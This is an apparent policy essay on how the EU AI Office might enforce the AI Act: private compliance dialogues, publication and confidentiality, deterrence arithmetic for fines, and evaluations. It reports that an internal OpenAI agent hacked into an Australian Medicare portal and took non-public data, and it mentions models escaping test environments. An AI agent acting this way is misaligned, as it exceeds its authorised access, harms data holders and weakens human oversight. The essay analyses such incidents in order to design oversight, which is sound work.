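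In May 2024 the US Supreme Court ruled 9–0 that the NRA had plausibly alleged a violation of its First Amendment right to free speech, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that an official "cannot do indirectly what she is barred from doing directly" (quoted in FIRE's *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*). The Court relied on a 1963 case in which a Rhode Island commission with no power to ban books wrote to distributors about books it disliked, and the distributors stopped selling them.

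Because the case was at an early stage, the Court assumed the allegations were true and left the NRA to prove them (The Regulatory Review, *A Unanimous Court Sides with the NRA in Free Speech Case*, 2024). In 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from the damages claim anyway, because the law had not been clear enough in 2018.

The alleged offer resembles regulatory dealing, in which a regulator ignores one breach in return for compliance elsewhere, except that the law did not require what Vullo allegedly wanted in return. An insurer that accepted would have avoided a penalty and had little reason to complain, while the NRA, which was not part of the discussion, would have lost its insurance. A private bargain can therefore benefit both sides while harming someone who never learns what they said.

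Dialogues between the AI Office and developers could raise the same problem. The AI Office might ask a developer to change how it tests models internally, although it is unsettled whether the AI Act covers such testing. Or it might suggest that a chatbot refuse to discuss a lawful subject. EU courts generally review only acts with legal effects, so a user who could no longer discuss that subject with the chatbot would have trouble challenging advice that the developer chose to follow.

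Large developers can defend themselves, as Meta, TikTok and X did when they took Ofcom to court. *Vullo* doesn't forbid informal regulation. Courts have to distinguish attempts to convince a company, which remain lawful, from attempts to coerce it, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024). After the Baumgarten rulings, eSafety began telling platforms in writing that its requests are voluntary. If a regulator also named the legal duty behind each request, a court would have something to review, and officials who couldn't name one would have a reason to drop the request.

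### People who are not asked

A large part of the appeal of settlement is that the parties consent to it, and Fiss asked who is entitled to consent for a large group that never chose a representative. Only the developer and the AI Office take part in a dialogue about an AI model, which leaves out the authors whose work trained the model and the organisations whose systems an AI agent has entered.

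The Commission's procedural rules for cases about models require it to hear a downstream provider, a business that builds on somebody else's model, before closing proceedings that began with that provider's complaint (Article 6, in the text the Future of Life Institute published as *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, 2026). The article gives no such right to other complainants and doesn't require the Commission to publish the closing decision. Only the developer under investigation can ask for access to the file.

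Under EU competition law, before the Commission accepts a company's commitments, it must publish a summary of them and give outsiders at least a month to comment, much as the FTC does with its consent orders. The AI Act's commitments procedure has no such step.

Consulting the public on every minor fix would often take longer than the fix. The objection is also weaker when one person has complained about their own data, since an amicable resolution needs that person's agreement. It is strongest for systemic risks, which threaten many people and have no obvious complainant.

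### Why regulators keep cases private

Companies may tell a regulator more if it keeps what they say confidential. The official whom Foo quoted said that OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about July's hacking incidents before the public knew. But the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post. If the official was right, the private channel worked, and one of the law's main authors didn't know that OpenAI had used it.

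Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of safety problems from pilots, air traffic controllers and others in American aviation, and removed identifying details before publishing them. The aviation regulator generally waives its penalty for an accidental breach if the person responsible reported it within ten days. This system protects individuals who fear for their careers, whereas a large AI company has less to lose from an honest report. But the system still shows that a regulator can promise not to reveal who reported a problem while publishing the problem itself.

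Private cases can also end sooner, because nobody has to agree on the wording of an announcement. But this hardly justifies never publishing, since a regulator can announce the outcome later. Ofcom announced the Mega settlement 18 days after closing the case, when the new safeguards were already in place.

The security argument is the hardest of these to answer. A notice explaining how an outsider could have copied a developer's model weights would help thieves if the fix were incomplete, or if other developers had the same weakness. Researchers who discover a software flaw commonly give its maker about 90 days to repair it before they publish. An AI regulator could delay publication in the same way, but some details, such as how users got a model to help with a weapon, may stay dangerous for years.

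### What the AI Act lets the Commission publish

*Article 78*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, sets out the Act's confidentiality rule for the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act. They must protect trade secrets and source code, inspections and investigations, security interests, and legal proceedings. They may request only data strictly necessary for their work and must delete it once they no longer need it. They can still issue warnings.

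Nothing on that list clearly covers the mere fact that the Commission raised a concern with a named developer and the developer changed something. The rule does protect open investigations, and naming a company might harm one, but that reason for withholding the name is much weaker once the case has closed.

In *Secrecy Without Oversight*, Gauci (2025) worries about a different effect, that companies will use trade secrecy to keep information from regulators. Gauci distinguishes publishing information from showing it to an authority in confidence, and wants companies to have 30 days to justify any claim of secrecy. Gauci overstates the barrier by treating "strictly necessary" as a limit on disclosure, when in the Act it limits what authorities may request.

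The procedural rules of July 2026 went some way towards Gauci's proposal. The Commission can set a deadline for a company to justify its secrecy claims for each document, and may treat the documents as non-confidential if the company doesn't comply. It can also publish protected information when there is an overriding interest, after giving the company a week to object. But these provisions concern documents from formal proceedings, so they don't apply to a dialogue that never leads to proceedings.

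#### The unnamed recipients

The Commission has kept more secret about its first information requests than Article 78 seems to require. In August, Virkkunen would not tell Euractiv which companies had received them, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately respond to Euractiv's questions. She again did not name any companies in a speech in Dublin on 14 October, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

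There are decent reasons for this. A request is not an accusation, but news of one could still lower a developer's share price. But the Commission also spared some developers because it had been in close contact with them, and outsiders who don't know their names can't judge whether they had earned that trust.

It could publish the questions without the names. Virkkunen did part of this on 9 October, when she told the AI Act's Scientific Panel that the security questions included whether developers run models in environments the models can't break out of. Any developer can check its own practice against a question like that.

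#### What politicians and campaigners have asked for

Members of the European Parliament can question companies in public but have depended on the companies' willingness to come. White's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* reports that Anthropic appeared before the internal market committee on 14 July 2026, where members asked about the security of its products. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, Anthropic declined another meeting, about the cyber risks of its Mythos model, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

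Uuk reports that two members, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, joined the November open letter calling for full enforcement and checks on developers' claims. The Future of Life Institute wants the rules for cases about AI systems to give stronger protection to third parties who provide the Commission with information. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading companies.

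Most of these requests would give more information to the Commission but not to the public. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would do more to inform people outside the Commission. Developers decide what "safe" means, which test results are conclusive and when to stop testing, but nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. The taxonomy would make the choices visible without dictating them. Readers could then see that two developers had stopped testing at different points, which they couldn't learn from a notice that both had "completed their evaluations."

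### What a judge adds

In October 2011 the SEC accused the bank Citigroup of selling investors about $1 billion of mortgage-linked securities without telling them that it had helped choose the assets and was betting against those assets. Investors lost more than $700 million. Citigroup agreed to pay $285 million without admitting or denying the allegations.

The deal needed approval from Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York. He refused, reasoning that a court can't tell whether a settlement is fair if nobody has established the facts. In June 2014 an appeals court overruled him, holding that judges may check that a settlement is lawful, clear and free of collusion, but can't make the SEC prove what happened. Rakoff approved the original deal two months later.

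The dispute delayed a $285 million settlement by nearly three years without changing its terms, but during it the SEC announced that it would start to demand admissions in some cases. Rakoff had a more direct effect on an earlier SEC case against Bank of America, where he rejected a $33 million settlement in 2009 and approved one for $150 million the next year. Review can also go badly for the regulator. When an Australian judge refused ASIC's A$35 million deal with Westpac, ASIC fought the case and lost.

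Fiss was sceptical of this kind of review because the judge has to compare the settlement with a verdict that was never reached, and by then both sides want the settlement approved. American judges must decide whether the government's antitrust settlements are in the "public interest", but Fiss thought the law gave them almost no guidance on how to decide.

Even so, a judge can ask what the company did and why the amount is so low, and the regulator has to answer in public. Nobody routinely asks those questions about the AI Office's dialogues. Binding commitments under the AI Act don't need a judge's approval either, so a court would examine them only if somebody with the right to sue did so.

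### Options between silence and full publication

Regulators already publish very different amounts about the cases they settle.

| Regulator and type of case | What outsiders can see | What they can't see |
|---|---|---|
| FTC, consent orders | The complaint and the order | Whether a court would have agreed |
| Ofcom, compliance remediation | In published cases, the company, the concern and the change | How many concerns Ofcom settled without a notice |
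| Ireland's DPC, amicable resolutions | Yearly totals, and details of cross-border cases in an EU register | How many concerned the same practice, from the totals |
| eSafety, informal notifications | Totals by type of harm and some removal rates | The reasons for most individual outcomes |
| ICO, cookie review | Results for a fixed list of 1,000 sites | Whether the sites stayed compliant |
| AI Office, compliance dialogues | That they take place, and their general purpose | Their number, and what changed |

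Other companies learn the most when a regulator names the company and gives its reasons, as Ofcom did with Mega. Being named can also damage a company that no authority has found in breach, so the notice has to make clear that there was no such finding.

Anonymous summaries avoid that harm but work less well in a small industry. A pilot's report is hard to trace because it is one of many thousands. If only a handful of developers have models with systemic risk, anyone who follows the news could identify the company from a summary about "a developer whose coding agent left its test environment". The AI Office could group several cases by theme and publish them once a year, but this would lose detail.

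Annual counts do not harm companies' reputations, but they need the right denominators. Suppose the AI Office raised 40 concerns in a year and developers agreed to fix 30. It could report that it had resolved 75%. If it then checked 12 of the 30 fixes and found that 3 had failed, and those 12 were typical, the real figure would be about 56%. A useful report would give the number of concerns raised, fixes agreed, fixes checked and fixes that failed, along with the number of developers the office had not contacted.

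The last option is to let outsiders read a sample of the closed files and publish only their overall judgement. This addresses the worry about capture best, because the reviewers can see whether leniency had a good reason. If 20 of 100 files contained an unjustified concession, a random sample of 10 would have about a 90% chance of including at least one. If only 5 did, the chance would fall to about 42%. With about 30 developers, reviewers could probably read every file.

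Random checks also change behaviour. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings repeated. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the experiment made these changes together, the results can't be attributed to the repeated readings alone.

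The EU already has suitable reviewers. The Scientific Panel consists of 60 independent experts who have signed confidentiality declarations and whose declarations of interest are public, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers lost control of models. Its members advise the AI Office, so they might hesitate to criticise decisions they helped to make. The Commission would also have to exclude anyone with a tie to the developer concerned.

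Article 78 requires the AI Office to delete the data it collects as soon as it no longer needs it, so the evidence behind a lenient decision might be gone by the time reviewers look for it. To keep its decisions reviewable, the office would have to count the review as part of the purpose for which it collected the data, or write down its reasons for each decision so that reviewers could still test them.

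## How often would an AI safety regulator have to enforce?

A developer tempted to take a shortcut considers how likely a penalty is and how large it would be. As a first estimate, Becker's rule is that a penalty deters if the chance of receiving it is at least the gain from the breach divided by the penalty. AI regulators have too short a record for anyone to measure that chance, so the estimates below are illustrations based mostly on assumed inputs.

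### The chance of a fine that deters

The European Commission's *Article 101* lets the Commission fine a model developer only for an intentional or negligent breach, and caps the fine at 3% of turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €30 billion might gain €300 million by skipping a safety step, such as a round of tests that would have delayed a release. The largest possible fine is €900 million, so the developer would have to expect at least a one-in-three chance of that fine to be deterred.

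One in three is a low estimate. The Commission must weigh the gravity and duration of a breach and take account of any commitments the company has made, so the maximum would be unusual. If the developer expects a fine of half the maximum, the required chance is two in three. Delay also raises the required chance. The Commission took about two years to fine X under the Digital Services Act. With the yearly discount factor of 0.8 that Scholz considered typical for an industrial company, a fine two years away counts for 64% of its value, so 33% becomes 52%.

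A company with a turnover of €100 million that gains €20 million from the same shortcut would come out ahead even if the Commission fined it every time, because its maximum fine is €15 million. Only an order to withdraw the model can deter this company. If withdrawal would cost it €40 million in lost business on top of the fine, about a 36% chance of both penalties would deter it. But withdrawal is a weak threat if the company has published the model's weights, since anyone who downloaded them can keep using the model.

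For companies with annual turnover above €500 million, the maximum fine is 3% of turnover instead of €15 million. That is about 11 days of sales, and fines cannot deter a breach worth more than that, however often the regulator imposes them.

### When sales grow faster than the fine

The 11 days are based on the previous year's sales, and the leading developers grow quickly. Anthropic's run rate, meaning recent sales projected over a full year, rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, according to You and Bye's *An update on AI’s most important number* (2026). If that growth was steady, Anthropic's turnover for 2025 was roughly $3.6 billion, and 3% of that is about $110 million. By the end of October 2026 its run rate was about $81 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), so it was making about $110 million in sales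 every half day.

In EU competition law, the "preceding year" is the year before the decision. If the Commission reads the AI Act the same way, a decision in 2027 would use turnover for 2026, which was very roughly $50 billion for Anthropic, based on published run rates. The cap would rise to about $1.5 billion, around fourteen times as much for the same breach. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports OpenAI's annualized revenue at the end of November. A similar estimate puts OpenAI's 2026 turnover at about $37 billion and its cap at $1.1 billion.

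The table shows how likely the maximum fine would have to be to offset the gain from skipping a safety step and releasing a model earlier. It assumes that the new model adds 20% to daily sales and that half of the extra sales are profit, so each day gained is worth 10% of a day's sales. OpenAI and Anthropic are only examples of size and growth.

| Time gained | Company with steady sales | OpenAI, fined in 2027 | Anthropic, fined in 2027 |
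|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 13% | 17% | 21% |
| 6 weeks | 38% | 52% | 62% |
| 3 months | 82% | Over 100% | Over 100% |

The results depend heavily on the assumption that the new model adds 20% to sales. If it added only 5%, every figure would fall to a quarter, and a 16% chance of enforcement would deter Anthropic from breaking the rules to gain six weeks. But if customers who choose the first model on the market tend to stay with it, the gain could be much larger than the table assumes. The gap between the columns should also narrow if Anthropic's growth slows, because last year's turnover would then be a better guide to current sales. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) notes a warning in the company's filing that growth may slow sharply.

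#### Penalties that run by the day

A penalty that grows with time could lower the required chance. The amending law of July 2026 added one for the chatbots and other AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75c AI Act Non-compliance, fines and periodic penalty payments*, the office can charge up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a company ignores an order or breaks a binding commitment. At the maximum rate, the payments would reach 3% of annual turnover after 219 days.

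Daily payments start only after a decision, so they press a company to stop the breach but don't punish what it did before. By then the AI Office knows about the breach, which makes the payments close to certain. On the table's assumptions, though, a company with steady sales would gain 10% of a day's sales for each day it kept the new model on the market and pay at most half of that in penalties.

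*EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a US bill in September 2026 with civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. The maximum for one violation would be about $91 million a year, if the penalty runs from the first day of the breach. That would hardly deter a company that gains $20 million a day from an early release. For a small developer, the penalty would exceed the AI Act's €15 million floor after about two months and keep growing while the breach stayed hidden. The bill would therefore work best against small companies and long breaches, where the AI Act's fines are weak.

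### The Medicare breach as a detection problem

So far the estimates concern the chance of a penalty for each breach, including breaches that the regulator never hears about. A case in Australia shows how much that can depend on the company. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the agency Services Australia runs it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament in November:

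- 19 June: An internal OpenAI agent, without the usual safeguards of public models, is researching medical spending. It hacks into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieves public and non-public data.
- By 12 August: OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs.
- 10 September: OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for tips from the public. The email reports a "security vulnerability" and says OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records.
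- 11 September: Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- 15 September: Services Australia confirms the vulnerability.
- 19 September: The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learn of the incident.

News of the breach took 92 days to reach the Australian prime minister's office. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the breach and another 29 to report it, and the Australian government took the last nine. The prime minister said disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). A reporting deadline would have shortened only the 29 days OpenAI took to report. Under a 15-day limit like California's, counted from 12 August, OpenAI's report would have been due on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI emailed it.

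A duty to keep records of agent runs and review them regularly would do more to detect breaches than a shorter reporting deadline. Services Australia learned of the breach from OpenAI, which found it by going back through old runs. A developer that kept no records, or didn't search them, would have had nothing to report.

#### Making disclosure the better choice

Heavy fines can discourage the disclosures a regulator relies on. Suppose a company knows of a breach and thinks there is a 10% chance that it will come out even if the company doesn't report it. If the fine for a hidden breach is €900 million, staying silent has an expected cost of €90 million. A company that thinks only about money will report the breach only if the fine for a reported one is below €90 million.

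If whistleblowers raised the chance of exposure from 10% to 40%, the regulator could fine reported breaches up to €360 million and companies would still do better by reporting them. The AI Office opened its whistleblower channel in August 2026, and its value depends on whether employees trust it. Outside auditors could have the same effect if they report to the regulator. Auditors whom the company chooses and pays may add little. Pollution auditors in Gujarat reported much more honestly after researchers changed who appointed and paid them.

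### Frequent evaluations, rare fines

A regulator can also look for breaches itself, but only with access to the models. Before August 2026, the Commission depended on developers to grant that access voluntarily. OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but "four to five meetings" with Anthropic about its Mythos model had not led to access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Only the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had been able to examine Mythos directly.

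The Commission can now fine a developer that refuses access, up to the same 3% cap as for other breaches. The Commission will always know about a refusal, so refusing is usually against the developer's interests. It makes sense only if the developer expects an evaluation to lead to something worse than the fine, such as withdrawal of the model. Ofcom can treat a service as high risk when the company's own risk assessment is inadequate, and giving the Commission a similar power would remove most of the benefit of refusing.

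Suppose ten developers each release three models a year that pose systemic risk, an evaluation uncovers a skipped safety step 80% of the time, and the Commission proves its case and collects the maximum fine for 80% of the breaches it discovers. The Commission would then have to discover 42% of breaches to reach the one-in-three chance in the first example. The number of evaluations this takes depends on how often breaches come out through incidents, complaints or whistleblowers.

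| Chance that a breach comes out another way | Share of releases to evaluate | Evaluations a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 52% | 16 |
| 25% | 28% | 8 |
| 40% | 3% | 1 |

The regulator has to choose models unpredictably, or developers could skip steps on the ones they don't expect it to evaluate. If one evaluation took four people six weeks, 16 a year would need about nine full-time staff, a quarter of the AI Office's safety team. Formal information requests take even less staff time, as the Commission showed when it sent more than 30 at once.

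These powers help the regulator discover breaches, but they probably don't deter other companies much, since the paper mills showed no measurable reaction to orders without a fine. A regulator that sent binding requests every month and never fined anyone would learn a great deal, but companies would eventually notice that the requests had no consequences.

The number of fines can be much smaller. If developers skipped a step in 5% of the 30 releases each year, there would be three breaches every two years on average. If each breach had a one-in-three chance of being fined, that would mean one fine every two years. If the threat of a fine deterred every breach, there would be none.

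### A regulator with thirty companies

About 30 developers received the AI Office's first formal requests. A group this small is easy to supervise in some ways. The regulator knows who they are, news of a case reaches all of them, and the largest can easily afford a fine, unlike most of the companies Ofcom has fined.

The largest developers also have customers and investors who may react before a regulator imposes any fine. If news of an investigation cut Anthropic's sales by 1% for three months, the company would lose about $200 million, more than the largest fine the Commission could have imposed on it in 2026. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion in purchase commitments and leases by the end of 2030, nearly all for computing capacity. That averages more than $100 billion a year, which exceeds its current sales. These commitments would make losing the European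 market very costly for Anthropic, which strengthens the threat of withdrawal, but they would also make a slow release costly, which makes shortcuts more tempting.

Having few companies to regulate has a disadvantage too, because companies learn how strict a regulator is from the cases they see, and with 30 companies they see few. A regulator that fined one breach in three would still let three breaches in a row go unpunished 30% of the time. A developer watching from outside could easily mistake such a run for weakness, so the regulator has to explain why it closed a case without a fine.

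Violations may also come in clusters. If one developer wins customers by releasing early, its rivals will feel pressure to do the same. In Nyborg and Telle's model, a regulator that can impose two fines a year, each three times the gain from a breach, can no longer deter breaches once more than six companies are in breach. A race between the leading developers could produce that many within a year.

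Contested cases would quickly use up the AI Office's staff. If each case needed ten people for two years, the 34 people in the office's regulation and compliance team could handle three cases every two years. If half of those ended without a fine, the team would produce three fines every four years. Stanciuc reports that the Commission is preparing investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic at the same time, and those two would take up 20 of the 34 people.

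### A minimum rhythm of visible action

A regulator that never acted would lose some of its power to deter even if every developer complied, because companies judge it mainly by its recent behaviour. The table uses Shimshack and Ward's estimates that a single fine cuts violations by 64% in the first year and by a less certain 27% in the second. It assumes that the effect is gone by the third year and that the effects of repeated fines don't add to one another.

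| One fine every | Average cut in violations | Average cut if the effect lasts only one year |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 64% | 64% |
| 2 years | 46% | 32% |
| 3 years | 30% | 21% |
| 5 years | 18% | 13% |

Only eight of the 23 authorities Shimshack and Ward examined fined a mill for excess pollution between 1988 and 1996, and those eight averaged one fine each every three years.

AI developers could remember a penalty for less time than paper mills do, or for longer. Developers replace their models within months, so a fine for tests on an old model may soon seem irrelevant. But 30 companies with large legal departments will study every decision, and a €900 million fine is harder to forget than one of $48,000. One visible penalty a year is a reasonable target. If developers behave like mills, penalizing them less than once every two years would lose much of the deterrent effect.

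To issue one fine a year, the regulator would need four cases open at any time, assuming each takes two years and half end without a fine. At an assumed ten people per case, that would occupy 40 people, slightly more than the AI Office's present team.

A regulator can start enforcing soonest by pursuing breaches that are easy to prove. Article 101 also covers incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the Commission's requests, and showing that an answer was false takes far less work than showing that a risk assessment was inadequate. Ofcom fined Im.ge eight months after its first unanswered notice. But eSafety's case against X over unanswered questions lasted more than three years, so a determined company can slow down even a simple case.

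According to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026), the draft procedural rules for AI systems would give the Commission five years to impose a fine. Any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. The restarts would help with breaches that surface late, but they would also let the Commission prolong a slow case by taking one formal step every few years, which other developers would hardly notice.

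### Harm that a fine can't repair

A regulator of paper mills could be pleased with a 64% cut in violations, because most violations do limited damage and a river can recover. Some of the dangers that AI safety rules address, such as help with a biological weapon, could cause severe and lasting harm. Suppose 1.5 breaches a year occur among 30 releases, and each has a 1% chance of leading to a disaster. Over ten years, the chance of at least one disaster is about 14%. If yearly fines cut breaches by 64%, that chance falls to about 5%, which most people would still find alarming.

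More frequent fines aren't enough to prevent the largest harms. A fine comes after the harm, and a company can't pay more than it owns, so any damage beyond that amount doesn't affect its calculations. Developers also take some risks by mistake, and penalties can make them more careful but not infallible. For such harms, the regulator has to examine the model beforehand and be able to block its release.

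Licensing would do that for every model. If each developer had to pass an evaluation before release, the regulator would catch a skipped step about as often as its tests could detect one, and refusing a licence would cost the developer sales without any fine. In the example, the regulator would have to evaluate all 30 releases a year instead of 8 or 16, and its delays would hold back safe models as well as dangerous ones. It could do fewer evaluations by requiring them in advance only for models above a certain level of capability, and using random checks and fines for the rest.

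Even a licence would not have covered the Medicare breach, because the agent was internal and OpenAI had not released it. The EU's AI Act could also fail to cover the July incidents. If its research exemption applies to them, the chance of a fine for such an incident is zero, however often the Commission enforces the rest of the Act.
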